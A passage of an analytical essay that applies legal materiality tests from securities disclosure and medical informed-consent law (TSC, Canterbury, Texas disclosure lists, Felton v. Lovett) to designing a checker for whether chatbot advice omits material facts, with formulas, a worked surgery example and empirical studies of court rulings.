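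Atkins also warned that an overlay would work only if companies used it. He has heard that some include disclosures because a competitor does, without considering whether the information is material. Lawyers may have to defend an omission in court but rarely face any penalty for including too much. The Business Roundtable, which represents large companies, supports the overlay but wants companies to be able to provide extra information without conceding that it is material.

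Investors' groups mostly worry about having too little information. CFA Institute (2026), an association of investment professionals, examined the latest annual reports of seven of the largest American technology companies. Amazon, which employs more than 1.5 million people, described its business in three pages with almost no numbers. Apple's discussion of its results took six pages. Apart from the financial statements, the longest section in every report covered risk factors, and at Meta it ran to 37 pages. CFA Institute judged that at some companies up to half of this section was boilerplate.

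These findings are awkward for supporters of the overlay because the SEC already tells companies to include only material information in the sections on business, results and risks. Companies have used that freedom to write short accounts of their businesses and long lists of generic risks. But the page counts do not establish that anything material is missing, and CFA Institute's members benefit from extra disclosure without paying to produce it. Exxon told the SEC that it spends 20,000 hours preparing its annual report, which has nearly doubled in length since 1999.

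CFA Institute mainly objects that the overlay would let managers decide what investors need to know, although managers may prefer to hide bad news and investors cannot see what they leave out. The lawyers and auditors who review managers' decisions also want to stay on good terms with them. In 2008, Bank of America asked its shareholders to approve the purchase of Merrill Lynch without disclosing Merrill's billions of dollars in estimated losses. Bank of America's lawyers had concluded that the losses were not material. The omission later contributed to nearly $2.5 billion in damages and penalties.

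The overlay would also make omissions harder to detect. Today, if a line item requires a fact unconditionally and a report omits it, anyone can see that the company broke the rule. Under the overlay, a reader could not tell whether the company had nothing to report, had judged the information immaterial or was hiding it. The SEC could reduce this problem by requiring companies to state which items they had omitted as immaterial, so investors would at least know what to ask about.

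The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), whose members include large pension funds, would combine specific rules with general principles. Specific rules make companies easy to compare but go out of date, while general principles adapt to each company but make comparison hard. The Council also doubts that long reports are still much of a burden. It quotes Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, who told Atkins in February that no human would read a thousand-page filing, but an AI system could find the one crucial footnote. Atkins called this a good point but brought up the cost of preparing such documents.

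If Foster is right, Marshall's warning in *TSC* about trivial information now applies less to company reports. It still applies to advice from a chatbot, because the user has to read the answer herself and may well have asked in order to avoid reading something longer.

On 13 November, the SEC proposed new rules on executive pay. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) describes them as "more principles-based", but several changes replace one fixed rule with another. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026), most companies would report pay for two executives instead of five. Three new tables would replace the main existing ones. Companies would have to report an executive's perks only if they totaled at least $150,000, compared with $10,000 now.

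Suppose a chief executive receives $100,000 worth of personal flights on the company jet and no other perks. The company must report the flights under the current rules but would not have to under the proposal. A checker could easily apply either threshold. But the flights would matter equally to investors under both, so at least one threshold must be wrong about whether they are material.

### The Texas lists

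Texas has used lists for medical consent for decades. The Texas *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* lets a patient sue a doctor who negligently failed to disclose risks that "could have influenced a reasonable person" in deciding whether to consent. That wording is closer to the "might" test the Supreme Court rejected for shareholders than to the "would" test it adopted. But the statute also created the Texas Medical Disclosure Panel, which decides in advance what doctors should tell patients about particular treatments.

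The panel keeps two lists. List A contains procedures that require disclosure, along with the specific risks of each. List B contains procedures for which doctors need not disclose any specific risks. According to Texas Health and Human Services, the state agency supporting the panel, the panel's members rely on their own expertise and on advice from medical societies. The panel publishes proposed changes and gives the public 30 days to comment. The statute requires the panel to look for new treatments at least once a year, or at another interval it chooses.

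Doctors do not have to follow List A for most procedures, but whether they do affects what the law presumes if a patient sues. If a doctor discloses the listed risks on the required form and the patient signs it before a witness, the law presumes that the doctor disclosed enough. The judge tells the jury about this presumption, and the patient must produce evidence to overcome it. If the doctor does not make the required disclosure, the law presumes negligence, although the doctor can still win by showing an emergency or that disclosure was not medically feasible. A doctor who says nothing about the risks of a List B procedure has the same protection as one who follows List A.

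A presumption of this kind makes most of the checking mechanical, though the list can still be wrong. It also means that a patient harmed by a risk the panel left out starts her lawsuit at a disadvantage, even if most people in her position would have wanted to know about that risk.

For a treatment on neither list, the doctor has the duty "otherwise imposed by law". The Texas Supreme Court has held that the general test then applies, which asks what could influence a reasonable person. New treatments therefore fall under this test until the panel assigns them to a list. The agenda for Texas Health and Human Services' *Texas Medical Disclosure Panel Meeting* (2025) included the risks of robotic-assisted procedures and whether to add routine catheter insertions to List B.

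Even List A leaves some questions to judgment. It includes procedures that use "prolonged fluoroscopy", a kind of continuous X-ray imaging. When doctors asked how long "prolonged" was, they were told they had to decide for themselves, since it could vary by patient. A checker with the list and a record of the procedure could not always tell whether the list applied.

The doctors on the Texas panel also have more influence than one would expect under a test based on what patients want to know. Seven of its 13 members are doctors, three are lawyers and three represent the public, and the panel cannot vote unless most of the doctors are present. In *Canterbury*, Judge Robinson had experts identify risks but did not let them decide which ones mattered to patients, whereas the Texas panel does both. The legislature moved slightly towards patients in 2025, when it added the public members and required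 at least one of them to have a background in health literacy.

### Inherent risks: Felton v. Lovett

In 2012 the Texas Supreme Court had to decide what counts as a risk of a treatment. Aaron Felton had gone to a chiropractor, Brock Lovett, with neck pain. On the third visit Lovett manipulated his neck more forcefully than before, and Felton immediately felt dizzy and sick, and his vision blurred. The manipulation had torn an artery in his neck and caused a stroke. Lovett had not warned him this could happen, although he had been reading an article about it that morning and an earlier patient of his had had the same injury.

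The jury found that Lovett had failed to disclose a risk that could have influenced a reasonable person, though it did not find that he had treated Felton negligently. Felton won about $743,000. An appeals court reversed the judgment because doctors in Texas must disclose only risks "inherent" in a treatment. Felton's expert had testified that a manipulation could tear the artery only if the artery was unhealthy or the chiropractor performed the manipulation badly, so the court reasoned that the danger came from something other than the treatment.

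Justice Hecht, writing for the Texas Supreme Court in *Felton v. Lovett*, disagreed. He wrote that a risk is inherent if it is directly related to the treatment and can occur without negligence, even if it affects only patients with a hidden weakness. This was surely the better reading, because a patient who cannot know whether his artery is healthy has good reason to want the warning. The court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide the remaining issues.

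Hecht's definition also excludes some risks that patients may care about. A doctor need not warn about a wrong diagnosis, a careless surgeon, a defective drug or an infection that any hospital patient could catch. These limits make sense in a lawsuit about consent, since a patient harmed by carelessness can sue over the carelessness itself. But someone who asks a chatbot whether to have an operation at her local hospital may care more about its infection rate than about a rare side effect. A checker that looked only for inherent risks would accept an answer that never mentioned infection.

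The statute's rules on medical and surgical care did not apply to Lovett because he was not a physician, so Hecht turned to the common law, which asks what a reasonable practitioner would disclose. He concluded that the statutory and common-law duties were the same in this case and probably in all cases, since a reasonable practitioner would tell patients what a reasonable patient would want to know. He also wrote that the panel's lists largely define the statutory duty and "inform the scope of the common-law duty", so a list can influence what courts consider reasonable even where it does not formally apply.

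### What lists miss and what they demand

Lists reflect what their authors had in mind when they wrote them. Regulation S-K has a line item for a company's physical property, which made more sense when factories accounted for more of the value of large businesses. CFA Institute found that the seven technology companies covered their property in a page or less. Most of them did not meaningfully discuss their research and development, although Alphabet alone spent $61 billion on it. A checker that only looked for each required heading would pass these reports even if investors most wanted to know about the research.

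A list can also require information that the person does not need. A Texas surgeon who wants to be sure of the presumption must go through the same form with a patient having the same operation a second time as with one who has never heard of it. Under *Canterbury*, the surgeon would not have to repeat dangers the patient already knew about. The repetition takes only a few minutes in surgery, but if a chatbot followed a separate list for every subject it touched on, the user could miss the one warning that mattered.

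The Texas arrangement handles these problems better than a list alone, because the general test still covers treatments the panel has not considered. But a checker for AI advice would often have to apply that test, and without a jury, since no list covers most of what people ask chatbots.

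## What a checker would have to compute

To apply either legal test without a jury, a program would need a procedure that takes a question and an answer and reports whether anything material is missing. No court or regulator has written the tests that way, so the translation below is original analysis. It follows the wording of the decisions where possible and makes some choices that judges have left open.

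The requirement is:

*For every candidate fact f, if the probability that a reasonable person facing decision D and already holding information M would find f important is at least t, then the answer must contain f.*

Write p(f | D, M) for that probability, F for the set of candidate facts and A for the set of facts in the answer. The answer is complete if, for every f in F:

p(f | D, M) ≥ t implies f ∈ A

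The value of p is the chance that a reasonable patient would find f important, not the chance of the event that f describes. If f is "this operation paralyses 1% of patients", the 1% is part of the fact, and p could easily be 90%.

A fact can be vital to one decision and useless for another. The commentary to the Ninth Circuit's *18.3 Securities—Misrepresentations or Omissions—Materiality*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, describes a 2025 case about a warning letter from the Food and Drug Administration. The letter was very important to healthcare providers, but the court reasoned that investors may have no use for instructions the agency requires a company to give doctors.

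### Candidate facts

The formula can only sort facts that are already in F. In court, the plaintiff supplies those facts. Northway named particular omissions from the TSC proxy statement, and the judges considered whether those were material. A checker that works before anyone has complained has no plaintiff, so it needs another way to find candidate facts. If a fact is left out of F, changing the threshold won't bring it into the answer.

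In medicine, the profession usually supplies the risks and treatments to be considered. The D.C. Circuit accepted in *Canterbury* that ordinarily only the doctor can identify the particular dangers of a treatment. In *McCulloch* (2023), the UK Supreme Court let doctors narrow ten possible treatments to four reasonable ones before the patient's perspective counted.

According to the full law report of the UK Supreme Court case *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2024), the family agreed with the health board that professional standards determine which treatments a doctor should know about. They disputed only who decides whether a known treatment is reasonable for the patient. Their lawyer objected that if doctors decide, information about a treatment "may never reach the patient", who has no other way of learning about it.

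Dr Labinjoh did discuss one treatment with McCulloch that she did not consider reasonable, which was draining the fluid around his heart with a needle. He had heard about it during his first stay in hospital, and she advised him against it. An adviser can therefore mention an option and reject it in the same conversation. This supports a generous F, although every rejected option adds to what the person must read.

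Whoever writes F also decides how finely to divide it. A 1% risk of paralysis could be listed as one candidate, or as separate risks of permanent paralysis and temporary weakness. Each separate risk might fall below a threshold that the combined risk would meet.

### What the person already knows

Marshall defined the total mix as the information "made available" to the investor. The Ninth Circuit's instruction refers instead to information the investor "took into account". A warning on page 90 of a report is available to every shareholder, but few will take it into account. According to the commentary, courts presume that a reasonable investor acts with care and seeks out relevant information, which narrows the difference between the two definitions.

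That presumption would make a test for chatbot advice useless. Some public website describes almost every surgical risk, so a patient presumed to have looked for relevant information would already have found it, and no omission would matter. In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court noted that patients can now easily find reliable medical information online. It took this as a reason to treat patients as capable of understanding their treatment, and did not suggest that doctors could therefore say less. *Canterbury* excludes from disclosure only dangers that are common knowledge or already known to the patient.

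For advice, M should contain common knowledge, anything the user has shown she knows, and the rest of the answer. A checker can read the conversation and the answer, but has to assume what is common knowledge.

The rest of the answer belongs in M because other disclosures can make a missing fact less important, as with the two chairmanships in *TSC*. But including it makes the requirement circular, because the answer must contain the material facts, and which facts are material depends on what the answer contains. The checker can avoid this circularity by testing a finished answer. It treats everything in the answer as known and checks whether any missing candidate has a p of at least t. Two different answers can both pass this test, because including either of two facts may make the other unnecessary.

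The Ninth Circuit's instruction requires jurors to judge materiality by the circumstances at the time of the omission. A researcher who built a test set from old lawsuits would therefore have to remove everything people learned after the omission.

### The reasonable person

The probability that a reasonable person would find a fact important could mean two things. It could be the share of reasonable people who would find the fact important, which a survey might estimate. Or it could measure how unsure the checker is about what the reasonable person thinks, assuming there is one correct view of that.

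Suppose everyone agrees that 30% of sensible patients would care about a small scar. If p is the share of patients who would care, it is 30%, but if it measures uncertainty about a single correct view, it could be close to zero or close to 100%, depending on whether a jury would think a reasonable patient cares about scars. The court opinions do not settle which reading is right. The example below uses the share because it is easier to compute. Someone still has to decide whose views to count, since some people would call a fact important only because they had misunderstood it.

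Rose describes a decades-long debate over whether the reasonable-investor standard is too uncertain. Writing the standard as a program would not end that debate, because the programmer would have to choose the population and critics could object to that choice.

### The threshold

The formula has two cut-offs. The word "important" implies one, and t is the other. In *TSC*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated them as almost the same thing. Marshall described the rival versions of the test as demanding different levels of significance, then restated this as a difference in how sure a court must be that the fact would influence the investor. A program has to separate the two because an effect can be almost certain but very small. For example, nearly every patient might slightly prefer the hospital with the nicer waiting room. The simplest approach is to define a fact as important if the person would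 seriously weigh it in deciding, even if she would make the same choice without it. The cut-off t then sets how likely it must be that she would weigh it this way.

No decision gives a number for t. Marshall's "substantial likelihood" must mean more than the bare possibility he objected to in "might", but it could mean 20% or 70%. Accounting standard-setters have tried to improve on the phrase, and their attempts show how imprecise such wording is. FASAB's *Materiality* records the deliberations of the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board, which sets standards for the US government's own accounts. In June 2018, several members thought materiality required more certainty than "substantial likelihood" conveyed, so the board changed the wording to "reasonably be expected". In October 2019, it considered "more likely than not" and rejected it as weaker than "could reasonably be expected".

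If "more likely than not" means any probability above 50%, the board's preferred phrase must mean a higher one. "Substantial likelihood" is also weaker than the board's phrase, but it could mean a probability above or below 50%. Many readers would have ranked these phrases differently, since "could" often suggests a mere possibility.

A separate board, FASB, sets accounting standards for American companies. NYSSCPA's *FASB Releases Raft of New Updates Aimed at Improving Disclosures* quotes its definition, under which an omission is material if it is "probable" that it would have changed or influenced a reasonable person's judgment. CFO reported that adopting this definition would make FASB's concept consistent with the one used by the SEC and the courts, although the Supreme Court's phrase is "substantial likelihood". FASAB had also considered "probable" but rejected it because its own guidance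 used the word inconsistently.

Judges also disagree about what number such phrases represent. *Legal Standards by the Numbers* reports a survey in which state and federal trial judges converted six legal standards into percentages. Their figures for "substantial probability", which is similar to Marshall's phrase, varied widely.

Under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction, a plaintiff must prove materiality by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. For a false statement, this puts one probability inside another, because jurors must find it more likely than not that there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider the fact important. For an omission, the instruction leaves out "substantial likelihood", and jurors decide whether a reasonable investor would have regarded the missing fact as significantly altering the total mix of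 information. If they followed that wording literally, their only probability threshold would be "more likely than not".

A designer could instead derive t from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the harm from leaving out a fact that the person would have found important, and c the cost of including one that she would not. Including the fact is better when the expected harm of omitting it is at least the expected cost of including it:

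p × L ≥ (1 − p) × c, so t = c / (c + L)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, t is 50%. If a harmful omission is nine times as bad as an unnecessary fact, t is 10%. Marshall's warning about an avalanche of trivial information concerns c. His wish to resolve doubts in the shareholders' favour suggests that L is larger, which would put t below 50%, but he did not say how much larger. c also grows with the length of the answer, because the twentieth unnecessary warning does more to hide the useful ones than the first.

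Economists can more easily treat the threshold as a number when a company's value provides a common scale. In *Damages and Materiality*, Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024) model managers who receive private news about their company's value between its required reports. Regulators in the model can adjust both the materiality standard and the damages for silence. A higher threshold can increase disclosure, because managers switch sooner from releasing only favourable news to releasing everything they learn. That result depends on managers who plan around share prices and lawsuits, so it is little help in setting t for a chatbot. A patient weighing paralysis against six weeks off work also lacks a common scale, such as a share price, for comparing the two.

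### A worked example

Suppose a woman with back pain asks a chatbot whether to have an elective operation. She knows that the operation is meant to relieve the pain and that any surgery can cause an infection. She has not heard of any other treatment. The table lists five candidate facts and an invented score for each, which is the share of reasonable patients in her position who would find the fact important.

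| Candidate fact | Score at first | Score once she knows about the exercise programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk of paralysis | 90% | 95% |
| 25% chance of no relief | 80% | 88% |
| An exercise programme works about as well | 85% | Already known |
| Recovery takes six weeks | 35% | 65% |
| Hospital parking costs £15 a day | 2% | 2% |

With t at 50%, the first column requires the answer to include the risk of paralysis, the chance of no relief and the exercise programme. The answer can leave out the recovery time, because most people who saw no other way to end their pain would accept six weeks off.

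But an answer that includes the exercise programme changes M. The woman now knows that she could treat her back without stopping work, so the six weeks become an important difference between her two options. The score for recovery time rises to 65%, so the answer must include recovery time too. A checker that scored the five facts only once would pass an answer that fails a second scoring with the same formula.

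A fact in M can also lower another fact's score. If the answer explains that most patients return to work in the seventh week, a separate statement of the recovery time adds almost nothing, and its score might fall to 5%. Because a fact's score depends on M, a developer can't look it up in a fixed list.

The choice of t affects only one of the five facts, the recovery time. At 30%, the answer must include it from the start, and at 70% it never has to. Between 35% and 65%, the verdict depends on whether the woman knows about the exercise programme.

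Scoring one fact at a time can also miss facts that are material only in combination. Suppose the operation can also leave a numb patch of skin and a stiff back, and each risk scores 40%. An answer that omits both would pass, even if 60% of patients would find the two together important. The *Canterbury* test allows for this because it covers a "risk or cluster of risks". In *TSC*, the Supreme Court considered the omissions about National's control separately and together, and reached the same conclusion either way.

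To be thorough, a checker would have to score every combination of missing facts. Five missing facts have 31 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. A programmer would probably test only small groups of facts that score just below the threshold, and accept that the checker would miss some larger combinations.

### Proving an answer complete

A critic can show that an answer is incomplete by naming one missing fact and arguing that its score is at least t. To show that an answer is complete, someone must rule out every candidate fact, and without a fixed list they can't know when they have checked them all. For example, a reviewer might check all five facts in the table, find nothing missing, and then learn that one patient in ten needs a second operation within five years.

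Litigation avoids this problem because plaintiffs allege particular omissions. If TSC and National had won at trial, the verdict would have meant only that Northway had failed to prove its case about the facts it named, not that the rest of the proxy statement was complete.

A checker can still be useful without proving that an answer is complete. If its scores are right, every omission it finds is a fault that the developer can fix. When it finds none, the reliability of that result depends on how thorough its search was, and a developer who advertised complete answers would be claiming that the search had missed nothing.

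A list makes the task finite. If the list has 12 items, the checker only has to check whether the answer contains each one. It does not need p, M or t, because the people who wrote the list settled those when they chose the items. Passing all 12 checks proves that the answer is complete only if the list contains every material fact, and none of the checks tests that.

### Three designs for a checker

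The simplest design is a fixed list for each common type of question, like the Texas lists for medical procedures. Anyone who reads the answer accurately will reach the same verdict, and developers know in advance what the checker will look for. A pass guarantees that the answer covers the list. However, the people who write the list have to choose items for a typical decision and a typical M. If they scored the recovery time at 35% because they had not yet thought about the exercise programme, they would leave the recovery time off the list, and an answer could pass without mentioning it.

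A program could instead generate a new list for each question and check the answer against it. The list can take account of what the user has said, and this method works for questions that nobody prepared for. However, a pass guarantees only that the answer covers the items on that list. Another run might produce a different list, so the same answer could pass one check and fail the next. Saving the list before the chatbot answers would at least prevent anyone from removing items that the answer missed, and would give critics something specific to dispute.

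Comparing lists from two generators gives a rough estimate of how many material facts both missed. Suppose one lists ten material facts, the other lists eight, and four facts appear on both lists. The second generator found four of the first one's ten, which suggests that it finds about 40% of all the material facts. If its eight facts are 40% of the total, the total is about 20. The two lists together contain 14, so about six are missing from both. This assumes that the generators miss facts independently, but language models trained on similar text will tend to miss the same ones, so the true number is probably higher.

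In a third design, the program classifies each missing fact as clearly material, clearly immaterial or contestable. It might require any fact that scores at least 80%, allow the answer to omit any that scores 20% or less, and send the rest to a person. American courts divide the work similarly, since a judge rules on materiality only when reasonable minds could not differ. In the back-surgery example, the recovery time goes to a person whether it scores 35% or 65%, while the program handles the other four facts.

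This design guarantees that a person decides every fact that the program scores as contestable. Whether those are the facts on which reasonable people disagree depends on how accurate the scores are. If the program gives 10% to a fact that half of all patients would care about, nobody will review it. A fact that never entered F also goes unreviewed.

Human review would be expensive. If a chatbot gave a million answers a day, each with one contestable fact that took two minutes to judge, the reviews would take more than 33,000 hours a day, or over 4,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The developer could save work by reusing each decision in similar cases, but the decisions would gradually become another list, with the same difficulty about M. For example, if a reviewer decided that the recovery time was immaterial for a patient with no alternative, that wouldn't settle whether it was material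 for a patient who had one.

It also matters who the reviewers are. *Canterbury* held that no expertise is needed to judge whether a risk matters to a patient, so if the developer hired doctors to settle the contestable cases, it would bring back much of the professional standard. A panel of ordinary people would be closer to a jury. The user is unlikely to wait for either, so the chatbot would need a default. Including the contestable fact would follow Marshall's preference for resolving doubts in favour of the person who lacks the information.

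### Asking before answering

The test in *Rogers* and *Montgomery* also covers risks that the doctor knows or should know would matter to the particular patient. The formula must therefore require the answer to contain f if p is at least t for either a reasonable person or this particular user. Because of the words "should know", an adviser can't excuse an omission by pleading ignorance of something it could have learned by asking a simple question.

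Asking about the woman's job can change the first score for recovery time. Suppose 20% of patients are self-employed or do heavy physical work, and 95% of them would find six weeks of recovery important. Among the other 80%, only 20% would. The average is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 20%, or 35%. With t at 50%, an adviser who knows nothing about her job may leave out the recovery time. If she is a self-employed builder, the score is 95%, and leaving out the recovery time is a serious omission.

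*Decision making and consent*, guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, says that doctors should not rely on assumptions about what a patient might consider significant, and should ask questions to find out which information might influence her choice. It separates risks that anyone in the patient's position would want to know from risks that matter to this patient for her own reasons. Doctors know the common risks from their training and experience, but the personal ones emerge only in conversation. A checker could look for the common risks in the answer alone, but it would need the whole exchange to judge whether the adviser had discovered the personal ones.

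The answers to an adviser's questions can also determine which options belong in F. If McCulloch had told Labinjoh that he was in pain, she would probably have prescribed a drug such as ibuprofen, unless there was a reason not to. A chatbot that recommended a treatment without asking about symptoms could not determine which alternatives it should mention.

An adviser cannot ask about everything, and most questions would waste time. A question is useful for completeness if at least one plausible reply would move a fact across the threshold or add a new candidate. A question about the woman's job meets that condition.

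Inviting her to raise concerns would not be enough, because she may not know what to ask. Judge Robinson added in a footnote to *Canterbury* that some patients are too frightened or ashamed to ask. "Would six weeks away from work be a problem?" is a better question, and it also tells her how long recovery takes. The chatbot could avoid asking by writing that people who cannot take six weeks off should consider the exercise programme first. That works for one or two common circumstances, but an answer with a sentence for every kind of user would be too long to read.

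A conversation can remove a requirement as well as add one. The UK Supreme Court accepted in *Montgomery* that a doctor need not discuss the risks with a patient who makes clear she would prefer not to. If the woman tells the chatbot that she has chosen surgery and does not want to hear about complications, an answer that omits the risk of paralysis might comply, but a checker that saw only the answer would mark it incomplete.

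The GMC also allows a doctor to delay sharing some information, provided that he tells the patient there is more to discuss, arranges to share it as soon as appropriate and records what remains. The information must then be complete by the time she decides, rather than in each conversation. A doctor can usually ensure this by booking another appointment before the operation. A chatbot cannot control whether the user comes back, so if it postpones a material fact, it should at least tell her that she does not yet have everything she needs to decide.

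## How courts apply the tests and what people say matters to them

Anyone who built a checker would want to test it on cases where the right verdict was already known. The Supreme Court's decisions provide few of these because the Court sent the main disputes back for further proceedings. But lower-court judges have ruled on materiality hundreds of times, and juries have decided hundreds of claims about undisclosed medical risks. Their verdicts could be used to test a checker if they depended mainly on how important the missing fact was. Researchers have also asked people directly what they consider important.

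### How often judges call a fact immaterial

Under *TSC*, a judge may settle materiality without a trial only when reasonable minds could not differ, so most lawyers assumed that such rulings were rare. Hoffman (2006) tested that assumption in *The "Duty" to Be a Rational Shareholder*. He collected 472 opinions from 1976 to 2004 that cited *TSC* or *Basic* and mentioned a reasonable investor or some similar figure. They came from the federal appeals court based in New York and the trial courts below it. In 44% of the 385 opinions that ruled on materiality, judges found at least one claim immaterial as a matter of law, which means they thought no reasonable investor could have considered it important. Hoffman had expected the figure to be below 10% if such rulings were rare.

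The 44% is a share of opinions, not of individual facts. Judges who considered three or more claims found at least one immaterial 53% of the time, compared with 39% for those who considered only one. Judges often write no opinion when they refuse to dismiss a case, so a collection of opinions probably contains too many dismissals. But the 44% could also be too low. Hoffman read the opinions himself, and his assistant checked only those in which he had found a ruling of immateriality, so she would not have caught any he missed. He calls the results preliminary.

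Other researchers found different figures. Rose cites a random sample of 100 opinions, 64 of which favoured the defendant on materiality at the earliest stage of the case. In a separate sample of 80 opinions from 2013, judges dismissed at least part of the case for lack of materiality in 19%. The samples are too different to combine, but even the lowest figure is high for a ruling that judges are supposed to reserve for obvious cases.

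Hoffman also recorded the judges' reasons. The table lists the most common ones in the roughly 170 opinions that found something immaterial. Some opinions gave more than one.

| Reason for finding the claim immaterial | Opinions |
|---|---|
| The matter was too small | 58 |
| Investors should have inferred the fact from what the company disclosed | 56 |
| Warnings cancelled out an optimistic prediction | 34 |
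| The market already knew | 25 |
| The statement was vague sales talk | 23 |
| Investors should have read other disclosures | 18 |

In one case, an energy company had inflated its revenue by $217 million with trades that cancelled each other out. The judge ruled that this was immaterial because it was only 0.3% of revenue, despite evidence that the share price fell when the trades became public. A checker that flagged the omission would be wrong by the standard of that ruling, even though investors apparently cared about the trades.

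Several of the other reasons depend on what the judge expected investors to know or work out. That expectation may be fair for shareholders in a public company, since professionals study its reports and trade on them, but it is a poor assumption about someone who asks a chatbot whether to have back surgery. A programmer who treated these rulings as the correct answers would train the checker to excuse an omission whenever a diligent reader could have filled the gap.

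The rulings also varied by plaintiff. Judges found at least one claim immaterial in 51% of cases brought by private investors, but in only 6.5% of those brought by the SEC. The SEC may choose stronger cases and argue them better, or judges may defer to it. Hoffman could not tell how much each explanation contributed. If deference accounts for part of the gap, judges could rule the same omission material when the SEC sues but immaterial when a private investor does.

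Hoffman found no significant change in the rate over nearly thirty years. But judges could dismiss the same share of cases every year and still treat similar facts differently.

### Why the reasonable investor is hard to predict

Rose argues that the reasonable investor standard creates more uncertainty than the reasonable person standard of ordinary negligence law, and that the uncertainty does more harm. One reason she gives is that jurors know little about investing. In a 2013 survey she cites, 53% of Americans said they had no money in the stock market, even through a retirement account. For specialised activities, negligence law specifies whose conduct sets the standard. Jurors compare a surgeon with a reasonable surgeon, and expert witnesses tell them what a reasonable surgeon would have done. Securities law has never specified its reasonable investor in this way, so an expert witness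 does not know whether to describe an amateur or a professional.

The amounts of money at stake make this worse. Thousands of shareholders can join one class action, and settlements averaged more than $5 billion a year in the decade before Rose wrote. A company that faces such a loss will often settle even if it would probably win. Few cases therefore produce a decision on materiality, and other companies get little new guidance. Companies may respond by leaving out helpful statements that someone could call misleading, or by adding trivial facts so that nobody can accuse them of hiding them.

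Companies have long asked for fixed rules instead. Rose accepts their complaint about uncertainty but rejects fixed rules because they would leave gaps that dishonest managers could exploit. She thinks nobody can measure whether the added certainty would outweigh that harm. Her argument is mainly about fraud, so it only partly applies to chatbots.

By Rose's reasoning, jurors should find the reasonable patient easier to imagine than the reasonable investor. Most of them have been patients, and they need no financial training to know whether they would worry about paralysis.

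### Verdicts on undisclosed medical risks

The best evidence on how juries apply the two consent standards comes from *Geographic Variation in Informed Consent Law* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2007). As of 2002, 25 American states and the District of Columbia used the patient standard, 23 states used the professional standard, and two used a mixture of both. The researchers gathered summaries of jury verdicts from 1985 to 2002, which private companies compile for lawyers and insurers. They excluded cases in which they could not separate the consent claim from an accusation of careless treatment, which left 714 verdicts from 25 states.

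In 555 of these, the patient accused a surgeon of failing to disclose a risk. Patients won 27% of these cases in states with the patient standard and 17% in states with the professional standard. To check whether juries in patient-standard states were simply more sympathetic to patients, the researchers also collected malpractice verdicts unrelated to consent. Patients won 36% of those in patient-standard states and 37% in the others, so general sympathy is an unlikely explanation.

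After the researchers adjusted for the size of the risk, the severity of the injury and several other differences between cases, the odds of a win for the patient (the ratio of wins to losses) were about 2.15 times as high under the patient standard. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.32 to 3.50, so the size of the effect is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear. The difference between the standards was still substantial in these verdicts, although the guide from Louisiana State University predicted that the practical difference would shrink. A developer's choice between the two standards would therefore have real consequences.

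Juries also responded to how common the risk was. Patients won 43% of the cases in which the chance of injury was about 1 in 10, and the figure fell steadily to 10% at 1 in 5,000. This fits *Canterbury*, which treats frequency as one of the two main considerations. The researchers detected no effect of severity, the other consideration, possibly because they grouped injuries into only three levels and 71% fell into the middle one.

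The 43% does not show how many juries thought a 1-in-10 risk was immaterial, because a patient could also lose if the jury believed the doctor's claim that he had mentioned the risk, or thought a prudent patient would have gone ahead anyway. Patients had lower odds of winning when what the doctor had said was in dispute. The summaries record who won but not whether the jury found the risk material, which is the finding a checker would need to reproduce.

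Even the size of each risk was uncertain. Four surgeons estimated the risks on a six-level scale from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. When a second surgeon estimated the risk in 65 of the cases, the two surgeons chose the same level only 42% of the time (weighted kappa 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement). *Canterbury* leaves estimating the risks to experts. A checker that relied on one expert's estimate could start with a large error, before it considered what any patient would want to know.

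### The cases that reach a verdict

Only about 5% to 15% of malpractice claims end in a verdict. When both sides can see who would win, they have good reason to settle, so the disputes that reach juries are probably closer than most. Disagreement among verdicts may therefore exaggerate how much people would disagree about ordinary omissions. The same problem affects the judicial opinions Hoffman studied, although he doubts that this theory of settlement predicts much about a single issue such as materiality. Lawyers may also take weaker cases to trial in states whose law favours patients. Studdert and colleagues found that the risks at issue were about equally common under both standards, which suggests that the mix of cases was similar in at least that respect.

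A more serious problem is that almost every patient who sues over an undisclosed risk has suffered the injury. If a surgeon fails to mention a 1% risk of paralysis to 100 patients, about 99 will avoid it and have no claim, so the jury sees only the one who was paralyzed. Psychologists have found that people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an effect called hindsight bias.

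Hoffman gives the example of a company that knows of a 1% chance that a strike will close one of its factories and slightly reduce profits, and does not mention it. The strike happens, the share price falls and the shareholders sue. The jurors should ask how important a 1% chance would have seemed before the strike, but they may find it hard to ignore that it happened. Studdert and colleagues acknowledge that the juries in their own data might similarly have misjudged what patients would have wanted to hear before treatment. A chatbot gives its advice before anyone knows the outcome, so a checker trained on verdicts might require warnings that seem important only in hindsight.

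### Asking investors: the puffery survey

A survey can avoid hindsight by asking about a decision nobody has made yet. Most of the evidence on investors concerns puffery, the legal term for sales talk so vague or optimistic that courts assume nobody relies on it. A court that calls a statement puffery can dismiss a lawsuit over it even if the statement was untrue.

In *Is Puffery Material to Investors?*, Padfield tested that assumption. As a judge's clerk, he had worked on a false-advertising case that depended largely on consumer surveys, and he wondered why courts did not also survey investors. He chose four securities cases in which appeals courts had dismissed statements as puffery. He wrote a short account of each company under an invented name, added the disputed statement, and asked readers whether they would consider it important in deciding whether to buy the shares.

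| Company in the original case | Disputed statement | Called it important |
|---|---|---|
| General Physics | Expected growth of 10% to 30% a year in the market for one division | 38 of 45 (84%) |
| Tellabs | Demand for a new product was exceeding expectations | 28 of 45 (62%) |
| Novell | A merger was moving faster than expected | 24 of 45 (53%) |
| Burlington Coat Factory | The company believed earnings could keep growing faster than sales | 21 of 45 (47%) |
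| Tellabs | Managers felt "very, very good" about growth | 15 of 45 (33%) |

In the General Physics case, the judges wrote that the forecast was too loose for any reasonable investor to rely on the company's statements. More respondents called that forecast important than any other statement, perhaps because it contained figures. The Supreme Court later set aside the Tellabs ruling, but on a different ground.

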